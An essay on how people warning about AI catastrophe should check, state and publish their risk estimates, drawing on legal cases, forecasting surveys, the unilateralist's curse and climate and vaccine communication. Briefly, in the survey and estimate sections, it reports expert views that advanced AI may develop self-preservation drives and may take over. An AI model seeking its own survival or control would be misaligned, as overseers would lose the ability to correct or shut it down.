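Sincerity clears a speaker only of lying. The careless believer is as sincere as the careful one, but could have prevented the panic by looking for a few more seconds. The philosopher W. K. Clifford made a similar point in 1877 with the story of a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought the owner was guilty of their deaths when it sank, however sincerely he trusted the ship, because he had no right to trust it on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, he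 would have been equally guilty if it had arrived safely. The careful believer, by contrast, is blameless even though the alarm was false, because any reasonable person would have raised it.

Anyone can find out within minutes whether a theatre is burning. Robin points out that in politics people disagree about whether there is a fire at all, and the same is true of AI. Humanity's survival would not show that a 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe was wrong, because the estimate allows for both outcomes. Holmes wrote in an unsent letter that "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly", meaning as a jury later judges it. No jury could judge a probability of extinction this way, so a fair critic has to judge how the warner arrived at the estimate.

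### The Hand formula and the warner's own figures

Judge Learned Hand's formula is a natural way to decide how much checking an estimate needs. It requires a precaution when the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Hand set it out in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the bargee who looked after the *Anna C* left her at a Manhattan pier at five one afternoon and went ashore. The next day a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held her and five other barges, and all six broke loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

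Hand ruled that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss. He relied on facts anyone in the harbour would have known, such as the short January days and the heavy wartime traffic, and put no numbers into his formula. He also took the burden seriously, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

The formula gives a strange result when a warner puts her own numbers into it. Suppose she believes that publishing an essay will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save an expected 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. She also believes there is a 1 per cent chance that the essay will contribute to one killing, an expected loss of 0.01 lives. The expected benefit is then 800,000 times the expected harm.

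Now suppose her editor wants to cut a harsh passage that would add 0.008 expected deaths. Cutting it is the precaution, and the burden is whatever the passage would have done to prevent extinction. The two sides are equal if the passage lowers the risk by a further one in a trillion:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.008

She has to cut the passage only if it does less good than that. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a trillion, so she need only hope that the passage helps a little. She could justify almost anything with the same arithmetic, including skipping a week of fact-checking, printing an executive's home address, or even lying, if she thought that an invented experiment would frighten a few legislators into voting the right way.

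### Repairing the calculation

One mistake in this calculation is to assume that publicity lowers the risk, when it may instead speed up the race. Let q be the probability that publishing helps, and suppose that it changes the risk by one in a million in either direction. The expected number of lives saved is then

8,000 × q − 8,000 × (1 − q) = 8,000 × (2q − 1)

| Probability that publishing helps | Expected effect |
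|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 lives saved |
| 60% | 1,600 lives saved |
| 50% | None |
| 45% | 800 lives lost |

Publishing would do great good if the figure is 60 per cent and would be a disaster if it is 45 per cent, but the evidence on racing is too weak for anyone to tell which is right. The effect of the harsh passage is also uncertain. In health experiments, very frightening messages worked no better than moderate ones, and an insult may put off a legislator who would have listened to the rest. If the passage is as likely to hurt the cause as to help it, it has no expected benefit to offset the 0.008 expected deaths.

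This repair gives warners a strong reason to find out what publicity does. But it doesn't protect a possible victim if the warner is even slightly confident that publishing helps. At 51 per cent confidence, the expected benefit is back up to 160 lives, which is far more than 0.01.

Many philosophers would object to the whole approach. They think there are things we may not do to people even when the overall outcome would be better, such as killing one patient to give organs to five others. On this view, a warner may not invent evidence, urge violence or publish a home address, even if doing so would do more good than harm. Moral constraints of this kind best explain why the liar is wrong. But they can't forbid everything that might contribute to a death, because then it would be wrong to drive to work. They therefore have little bearing on ordinary carelessness, such as failing to check an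 estimate.

Even if a large enough disaster can override the constraint against lying, as some philosophers say it can override constraints on defensive violence, a warner would have to show that her lie would prevent the disaster. But people may well discover the lie and stop believing true warnings too.

The most useful fix is to stop letting warners supply all the figures. An English court did something similar in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). People warned a farmer for weeks that hay he had stacked near his neighbour's cottages might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. If honest judgement were enough, people with poor judgement would owe less care.

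By this standard, a warner can count a benefit only if there is evidence for it that an informed person who doesn't share her view of AI would take seriously. There is some evidence that warnings get legislators' attention, so she can count that in favour of publishing. She has no evidence that the harsh passage adds any benefit. The same standard applies to an executive who believes that AI will cure cancer and that even a careless reassuring statement must therefore save lives.

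### How low is the bar for raising a risk?

Demanding too much evidence would also be dangerous, because a warning is most useful before the danger is certain. Huw Price, a philosopher who has directed research on extreme risks at Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering.

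Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, a contractor, had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that NASA should postpone it. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, but NASA engineers thought the true risk was about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

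Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI have a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. He compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution has the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An expert who dismisses the danger must allow for the chance of being wrong, which would have to be extremely small.

The obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who promises such a vast reward that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Price thinks the worry is reasonable in general and would rely on experts to screen out fanciful claims. But he points out that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

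Price makes a good case that people should be free to raise a risk on modest evidence, but he doesn't show that modest evidence justifies giving it a high probability. Saying that a catastrophe could happen and that somebody should check requires little more than a plausible account of how. Someone who puts the probability at 95 per cent is claiming that nearly every way for things to go well will fail, and needs evidence for that.

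The argument is also strongest when false alarms do little harm. A hospital that checks a healthy man for a heart attack loses an hour, and postponing a shuttle launch takes a few days, but the false alarm at the Italian Hall led to 73 deaths. The Thiokol engineers warned people who could simply delay the launch, whereas a warning to the public may also start a race or frighten someone into violence. The bar for a public warning should therefore be somewhat higher, but still low if the danger is to everyone alive.

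### When many people could publish

A warner may check her evidence well and still misjudge whether publishing it will help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why groups of well-meaning people are especially prone to this mistake. Suppose several people could each publish the same information, and one publication is enough to have the full effect. Each person estimates the net benefit of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. Even if most of them correctly judge that publishing would be harmful, the most optimistic person decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

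If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking that publication would do good, and N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, publishing has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This makes p, the chance that any one person wrongly decides to publish, about 16 per cent. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50 per cent, and with 20 it is about 97 per cent.

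One of their historical cases resembles a warning. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project because he came to think he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

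They propose that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the group's bias. They can share their reasons, take a vote, or, if they can't consult each other, imagine how a vote would go. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to publish could act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but the estimate should exceed 0.54 if two people could publish and 1 if four could.

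Whistleblowers are the main difficulty for this proposal. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, and many of us are glad he acted without asking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. They also suggest people in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

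AI employees have strong reasons to defer too, since they may lose their jobs and shares if they speak. And the model is a bad fit for a general estimate of catastrophe, because so many people have already published one that another changes little. It fits an unpublished discovery much better, since if 20 researchers know about a dangerous technique, any one of them can reveal it irreversibly. A researcher who wants to publish should first talk to someone who would oppose publication, preferably outside her own circle. Friends who share her assumptions have probably made the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little.

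The curse can also work in reverse. If a company lets any one of five reviewers block a warning, the reviewer most pessimistic about publishing decides, and the company suppresses too many warnings.

### What a careful estimate includes

Readers learn very little from a single number, because experts' estimates run from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gave 20 per cent. A single survey can also support different headlines. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison with their audience, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. A warner who quotes the mean should also give the median.

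Readers also need to know why experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

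Critics who haven't read this literature may have skipped it because they have good reasons to doubt it, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The survey is better evidence of what the dispute is about than of who is right. If her estimate depends on AI developing aims of its own, a careful warner would say so and give her reasons for expecting this.

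A warner also has to define the catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future within those ten years. Lists of estimates often include only the 46 per cent figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe more narrowly, as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Warnings without numbers are even vaguer. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, which one reader might take to mean 2 per cent and another 40 per cent.

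The time span matters just as much. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher gave a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI "could kill all humans". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no period in its headline, while Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* specified the next ten years in its own. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 per cent chance over ten years implies about 55 per cent over 75 years, whereas a 10 per cent chance over 75 years implies only about 1.4 per cent over the first ten. The word "could" is also ambiguous, since an AI that is able to kill everyone may never do so.

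Small changes in a question can greatly change people's answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" after seeing examples of other unlikely events. Many of them probably had no settled number in mind. Experts have thought about the question for longer, but a warner who is unsure should still give a range. The range is most helpful if she explains it, for instance by saying that she puts the risk at 5 per cent if governments agree on strict controls and 40 per cent if they don't.

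Agreement among many sources is weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent. A warner also should not treat support for a policy as an estimate of risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. Someone could reasonably want that even if they put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, so the result does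 not show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is.

#### Forecasting records and correction

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but we can check forecasts of the steps that might lead to it, and the record so far should make everyone humble. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, put the chance at 2.3 per cent and experts put it at 8.6 per cent, but AI reached the standard in July 2025. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction, so we can't use it to choose between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

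Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from spring 2026 about software tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of the year AI would manage tasks that take a human expert about three to three and a half hours. For eight-hour tasks, their median dates were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. Before the survey closed, METR published results for a newer model, so some of the answers were based on old information.

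An estimate of catastrophe needs a date, and the warner needs to revise it when the evidence changes. She can make this easier by publishing predictions that can be checked within a year or two, and by naming results that would lower her estimate. If she finds a serious mistake, she should correct it as prominently as she made the original claim, because a correction at the bottom of an old web page won't reach most of the people she frightened.

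Not every speaker owes all of this. Checking an estimate takes about the same work whether ten people or ten million will read it, but a mistake can do far more harm if ten million do. By Hand's reasoning, then, the author of a bestseller owes much more care than a student answering a question at dinner, who can just say that the answer is a guess. Urgency matters too, because delay is part of the burden of checking. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault the night before a model's release may have to raise the alarm before she can rule out every innocent explanation, but she can still say which ones she hasn't checked.

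## What is lost when sincere estimates are withheld or softened

An expert who has carefully checked an estimate of the risk of catastrophe may still withhold it, soften it or publish a lower one because of how frightened listeners might react. A withheld estimate can't provoke anyone to violence, but any of these choices misleads the public about what experts believe. It also gives people a reason to distrust even the experts who have said exactly what they think.

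### Ten experts

Suppose a newspaper asks ten experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and their sincere answers are 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The three most worried experts fear that people will blame them for the next attack. They could refuse to answer or say 10 per cent, which is high enough to make them sound concerned but no higher than some colleagues' answers.

| What the three most worried experts do | Mean | Median |
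|---|---|---|
| Give their sincere estimates | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| Say nothing | 4.9% | 5% |
| Say 10 per cent | 6.4% | 7.5% |

Either way, the published mean is only about a quarter to a third of the true one. The median changes much less, and not at all if the three say 10 per cent. But readers can't tell from a median that a few informed people expect a disaster. If eight engineers think a bridge is sound and two think it will probably collapse, the median engineer thinks it is sound, but drivers would still want to hear from the other two.

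Silence lowers the mean more than the false answers do, although most people would consider lying worse. Silence is at least easier to notice. If the newspaper reports that three of the ten experts declined to answer, readers can wonder why, but five experts answering 10 per cent would not look suspicious.

Suppose readers suspect that some experts understate their estimates. Of the five experts who say 10 per cent, two mean it, and the average sincere estimate among the five is 34 per cent. A reader who knew this could replace all five answers with 34 and recover the correct mean, but she would be badly wrong about the two honest experts. In practice she knows neither that average nor which answers to correct. The experts who say 1 per cent may really believe 5. Someone with excellent reasons for a very low estimate therefore has to persuade listeners who assume he is protecting his job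 or trying to keep the public calm. This gives people who think the danger is small a reason to want worried colleagues to speak freely.

When only some of the worried experts soften their estimates, the intermediate views disappear from public debate. If experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 and 50 per cent say 10, while one who puts it at 80 says so openly, no published estimate falls between 10 and 80. The expert at 80 then looks like a crank, and a newcomer who becomes seriously worried has only that most extreme expert to turn to.

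Experts have forecast AI progress badly, so all ten estimates may be poor, but softening still makes their average worse. Honest errors partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, while softening shifts each affected estimate in the same direction.

### How silence spreads

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because of perceived social pressure, such as by praising a government you hate. His related term, "knowledge falsification", fits estimates better because they are beliefs, not preferences, but the mechanism is the same. People weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the penalty for expressing them, and the penalty is usually smaller when others are expressing the same view.

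The ten experts illustrate how little pressure may be needed to silence people. Suppose that nobody will publish an estimate at least double the next highest published one. At first all ten speak, because 80 is less than double 50. Then an employer forbids the expert at 80 per cent to talk to reporters. The expert at 50 per cent is now at more than double the next estimate, 20, and goes quiet. The expert at 20 per cent is then at exactly double the next one, 10, so she goes quiet too. The employer's ban has silenced three experts, although two of them may work for somebody else.

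This can reverse just as quickly if one person stops caring about standing out. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. They were surprised because they knew their own discontent but had underestimated their neighbours'. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

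Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned in alarm at what he had seen during three years there, and that at least one other Anthropic researcher warned publicly the same month. But they may simply have been reacting to the same evidence.

Kuran's theory allows for people inflating low estimates as well as muting high ones. In a circle of friends who all expect a catastrophe, a researcher who privately puts the risk at 1 per cent may feel pressure to say 10. Warnings about AI can also win an author fame and millions of readers. Nobody has measured whether the pressure to overstate or to understate is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a company, a university and a campaign group.

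Kuran also thought that falsification eventually changes what people sincerely believe, because they never hear the arguments for the hidden view. A student who never hears anyone put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent won't learn why someone might put it at 50. Critics of high estimates lose out too, because if the reasons for saying 80 per cent are bad, they can't refute them until someone publishes them. This is one of Mill's arguments for letting people express even false opinions.

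### Climate scientists and drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found more evidence that climate scientists understate than that they exaggerate, a common accusation from opponents of climate policy. They argue that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Their main evidence is a comparison of forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, predicted that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Global temperature also rose at a rate in the upper part of the range the panel had predicted. But the panel's first report had predicted more warming than occurred.

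When the panel prepared its 2007 report, parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets were changing much faster than its models had predicted. The panel left any further acceleration out of its figures and forecast a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It explained the omission, but considered and rejected presenting the range as a probable lower bound. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible with the research then available.

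An underestimate alone doesn't show that experts muted their views. The forecasters who thought AI was very unlikely to win mathematics gold by 2025 underestimated it badly, though they had no obvious reason to hide what they thought. More direct evidence comes from Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He told an interviewer that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report", and he thought they were afraid of crying wolf. This is one scientist's account of his colleagues, but another ozone researcher, Neil Harris, agreed that each report had underemphasized the extreme possibilities.

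The fear had some basis. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the late winter was warm, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of trying to create a panic for political reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would wait for a complete story before issuing another such press release. In 2011, after an unusually cold winter, the Arctic lost about as much ozone as the Antarctic had in some years.

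Political attacks don't fully explain why scientists understate their conclusions. Brysse and colleagues point out that in the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though this theory threatened no industry. They suggest that scientists value restraint so highly that a dramatic conclusion feels unscientific. If so, some experts understate their estimates without noticing, and it would be unfair to call them liars.

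Brysse and colleagues also separate two stories that Shanklin had treated as one. The boy who cried wolf lost his credibility, so nobody came when a real wolf did, whereas the other animals believed Chicken Little and ran in panic to a fox, who ate them. Of scientists who soften their estimates to avoid losing credibility as the boy did, Brysse and colleagues ask, "What is credibility being preserved for?"

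### The L'Aquila trials

Reassurance can also kill people. In early 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict a large one by measuring radon gas. Scientists had no good reason to trust his method, and officials reported him to the police for causing alarm.

On 31 March, Italy's civil protection agency held a meeting of experts in the city. Police happened to record a telephone call in which the agency's head described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public. One of the scientists, Enzo Boschi, said at the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that nobody could rule it out. But residents heard the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, tell a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy,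 and agree that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who then died. News reports often wrongly claimed that the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Many residents usually went outside after a tremor, but relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had said.

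In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had requested. The physicist Luciano Maiani, who headed the national commission on major risks, resigned in protest. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding that he, not the scientists, had given the reassurance. Italy's highest court upheld these rulings a year later.

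The final outcome seems roughly fair. The scientists sincerely thought the danger was small and uncertain, and De Bernardinis turned that into a claim that there was none. His case differs from that of a silent AI researcher, because he told people something false about an immediate danger they could have avoided by sleeping outdoors. But it undermines the idea that someone who calms the public takes no risk with other people's lives. If speakers can be to blame for alarming somebody into committing arson, they can also be to blame for reassuring somebody into staying indoors before an earthquake.

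### Masks and vaccines

In February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks would not stop the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that health workers needed them to care for patients. Readers asked why masks would protect a nurse but not them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised people to cover their faces in public. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said officials had been worried about a shortage.

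Calling this simply a lie would be unfair, because the evidence on how well ordinary people's masks worked was weak, and by April scientists had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which strengthened the case for masks. But Adams could have said that masks might help a little and that nurses needed them first. Instead he mixed a claim about evidence with a concern about supply, so the public couldn't tell whether the evidence or the supply had changed in April. Nobody knows how much this reduced trust in officials, since other things were also damaging it that year.

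Experiments on vaccine messages provide better evidence. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague, reassuring messages with ones that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the research involved more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

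Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

A British trial compared persuasive messages about COVID vaccination with balanced ones that described the vaccine's risks, benefits and uncertainties. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people trusted the balanced messages just as much, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted them slightly more. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant people. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these,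 about 61 per cent complained that important information was missing, but 91 per cent complained that the messages were hard to understand. The survey is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may misjudge what caused their opinions.

These studies measured people's reactions soon after a single message in which health authorities described a product. An AI expert who publishes a personal estimate may not gain trust in the same way. Openness can also do harm, as the experiments confirm and the 1995 pill scare showed on a larger scale. People who refuse a good vaccine after an honest description of its side effects may die. The argument for openness is that the authorities will need the public's trust again, in the next epidemic or when the next vaccine is better.

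### Is a scientist always obliged to be open?

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that sincerity, openness, transparency and honesty are not always virtues when scientists address the public. Most of us can't check what scientists tell us, but we can reasonably rely on them if their public claims meet demanding standards of evidence, whatever a particular scientist privately believes. On this view, a climate scientist who speaks for the IPCC should report the panel's range for sea level rise even if she personally expects twice as much.

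John also argues that openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve, because many people have a false picture of how science works. Someone who imagines that scientists never argue or take sides may be shocked to see them do both. In 2009 hackers published thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics seized on one that mentioned a "trick" for presenting temperature data. Several inquiries found no fraud, but the episode damaged the researchers' reputations.

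The argument works best where a scientific community has agreed standards and a body that applies them. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe have neither, and an estimate of 1 per cent rests largely on personal judgement, as does one of 50 per cent. A journal could consistently refuse to publish any such estimate. But an expert who withholds a 50 per cent estimate for lack of evidence, while colleagues continue to publish estimates of 1 per cent, helps to apply the standard only to high estimates. High standards of proof can also delay a warning until it is too late to be useful.

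Whether an expert may ethically mute a sincere estimate depends a great deal on how the expert does it, and John's distinction between a scientist's private belief and an official finding still helps here. An expert might, for example, sincerely believe that the risk is 50 per cent.

An expert lies if he says the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, doesn't believe it, and wants others to. This is very hard to justify, because people ask an expert for an estimate so that they can rely on it. If he later admits the truth, they will have reason to doubt his other answers too.

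A researcher withholds his estimate if he declines to give a number. Nobody has to answer every question, and a researcher who has never worked on the subject may help the public by keeping quiet. Silence becomes wrong when he has a duty to warn, for instance because he helped to build the system, or when people will take his silence for agreement. If he signs a company's statement that the risks are under control, he can't defend himself by saying he never gave a figure.

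Someone who puts the risk far above 5 per cent softens his estimate if he says "there is a serious risk" or "more than 5 per cent". Both statements are true, but people expect a cooperative speaker to give the most informative relevant answer. Someone who asks how many drinks a driver has had, and hears "more than one", will not imagine nine. "More than 5 per cent" likewise suggests something like 6 or 10. "A serious risk" is less misleading because it suggests no particular number, but it gives a regulator very little information.

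He chooses a venue if he gives his full estimate of 50 per cent to a regulator or a technical journal and turns down a television interview. This is the easiest form of restraint to defend, as long as he doesn't tell reporters something different. A doctor who gives a patient a diagnosis in private has hidden nothing from the patient. But the public, unlike the other patients on the ward, has its own stake in what is being disclosed. If officials hear 50 per cent in private while voters hear only that experts have concerns, voters can't judge whether the officials are doing enough.

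People who dislike inflammatory warnings often reply that choosing one's words is not deceit, and they are right, since the harshest words are not automatically the most honest. Word choice affects honesty when it would change what listeners believe about the danger. If a campaigner stops calling executives murderers, her audience may think better of the executives, but it learns as much as before about the risk from AI. If she changes "will probably" to "could", she has changed the estimate. A warner who is asked for calmer language can therefore fairly ask whether the critic wants her to change only her tone or also her estimate.

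### Giving violent listeners a veto

If a statement were blameworthy whenever it led some listener to commit violence, what people could say without blame would depend on the most violent member of their audience. Two authors could publish equally careful books, one on AI and one on pensions, and only the first would be to blame if a reader of the AI book firebombed a house and no reader of the pensions book turned violent.

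The rule would also silence both sides of many disputes. In the abortion dispute, neither side could publicly state its view of what is at stake. Some people who believed that abortion is murder have killed doctors, and in 2022 someone angry about a draft ruling against abortion rights travelled with a gun to the home of Justice Brett Kavanaugh. In the AI dispute, enthusiasts who say that AI will save millions of lives would have to stop saying so too, since some of them have threatened people who want to delay it.

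Worse, the rule would reward violence. Anyone who wanted to discredit warnings about AI could commit a crime in the name of the people giving them, and an extremist who despised moderate campaigners could silence them the same way.

American lawyers use the term "heckler's veto" for a related problem, in which a speaker's opponents threaten disorder and officials respond by stopping the speaker. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's system of charging more for parade permits when it expected a hostile crowd. Policing one civil rights march there had cost over $670,000, but a fee that rose with the expected anger would have made unpopular speech expensive. With AI warnings, the danger comes from people who agree with the speaker, but the veto similarly lets a violent minority decide what others can hear.

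A critic who accepts all this can still reasonably ask warners to weigh the risk of violence alongside other harms. But the critic then has to count the harms of withholding or softening estimates too, and show that it would reduce violence. It might instead increase violence, because angry people seem more likely to endorse violence when they feel that nobody in power is listening. Someone who discovers that experts privately put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent while publicly saying 10 per cent also has good evidence that the public debate was a sham.

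### Treating critics as threats

An accusation of incitement can damage a campaign even if it never reaches a court. Donors may withdraw, and employers may forbid their staff to attend meetings. AI companies and their investors stand to gain from this, because many campaigners want laws that would cost them money. Accusers with this financial interest may be sincere, but their interest is a good reason to ask for specific evidence of what a speaker said and whom it influenced.

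The accusation can also encourage companies to watch their critics. In September 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. His evidence included a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats, which listed activism along with terrorism and crime.

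The other was a 2025 podcast. A security manager at Anthropic said that during an executive's visit to a major city, Samdesk, which sells alerts about developing incidents, gave the company about an hour's notice that a protest would start early. Staff then took the executive to a hotel by another route and through a service entrance. A colleague said the aim was to make security work "proactive and predictive and preventative". Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, and Common Dreams repeated the phrase in its headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026).

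The evidence supports a more modest claim. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) has an equally dramatic title, but the article explains that the advertisement doesn't mean Anthropic sees every activist as a threat. Nothing in the podcast suggests that the company can predict who will commit a crime, or that it investigated individual protesters or reported them to the police. There is also no evidence that it used its AI model, Claude, to follow the protest. Anthropic's rules forbid customers from using its products for predictive policing.

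Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this helps it notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. It has reason to worry, as The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home. He said that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, and a guard hearing this can't easily tell whether it is a threat or a warning.

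Anthropic has also reported people to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a user who told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and that Amodei was his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police, and a spokesperson said, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." The man said he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic would not show officers the messages, so they had to rely on its description of them. Brinsa complains that the company has published no threshold for such reports.

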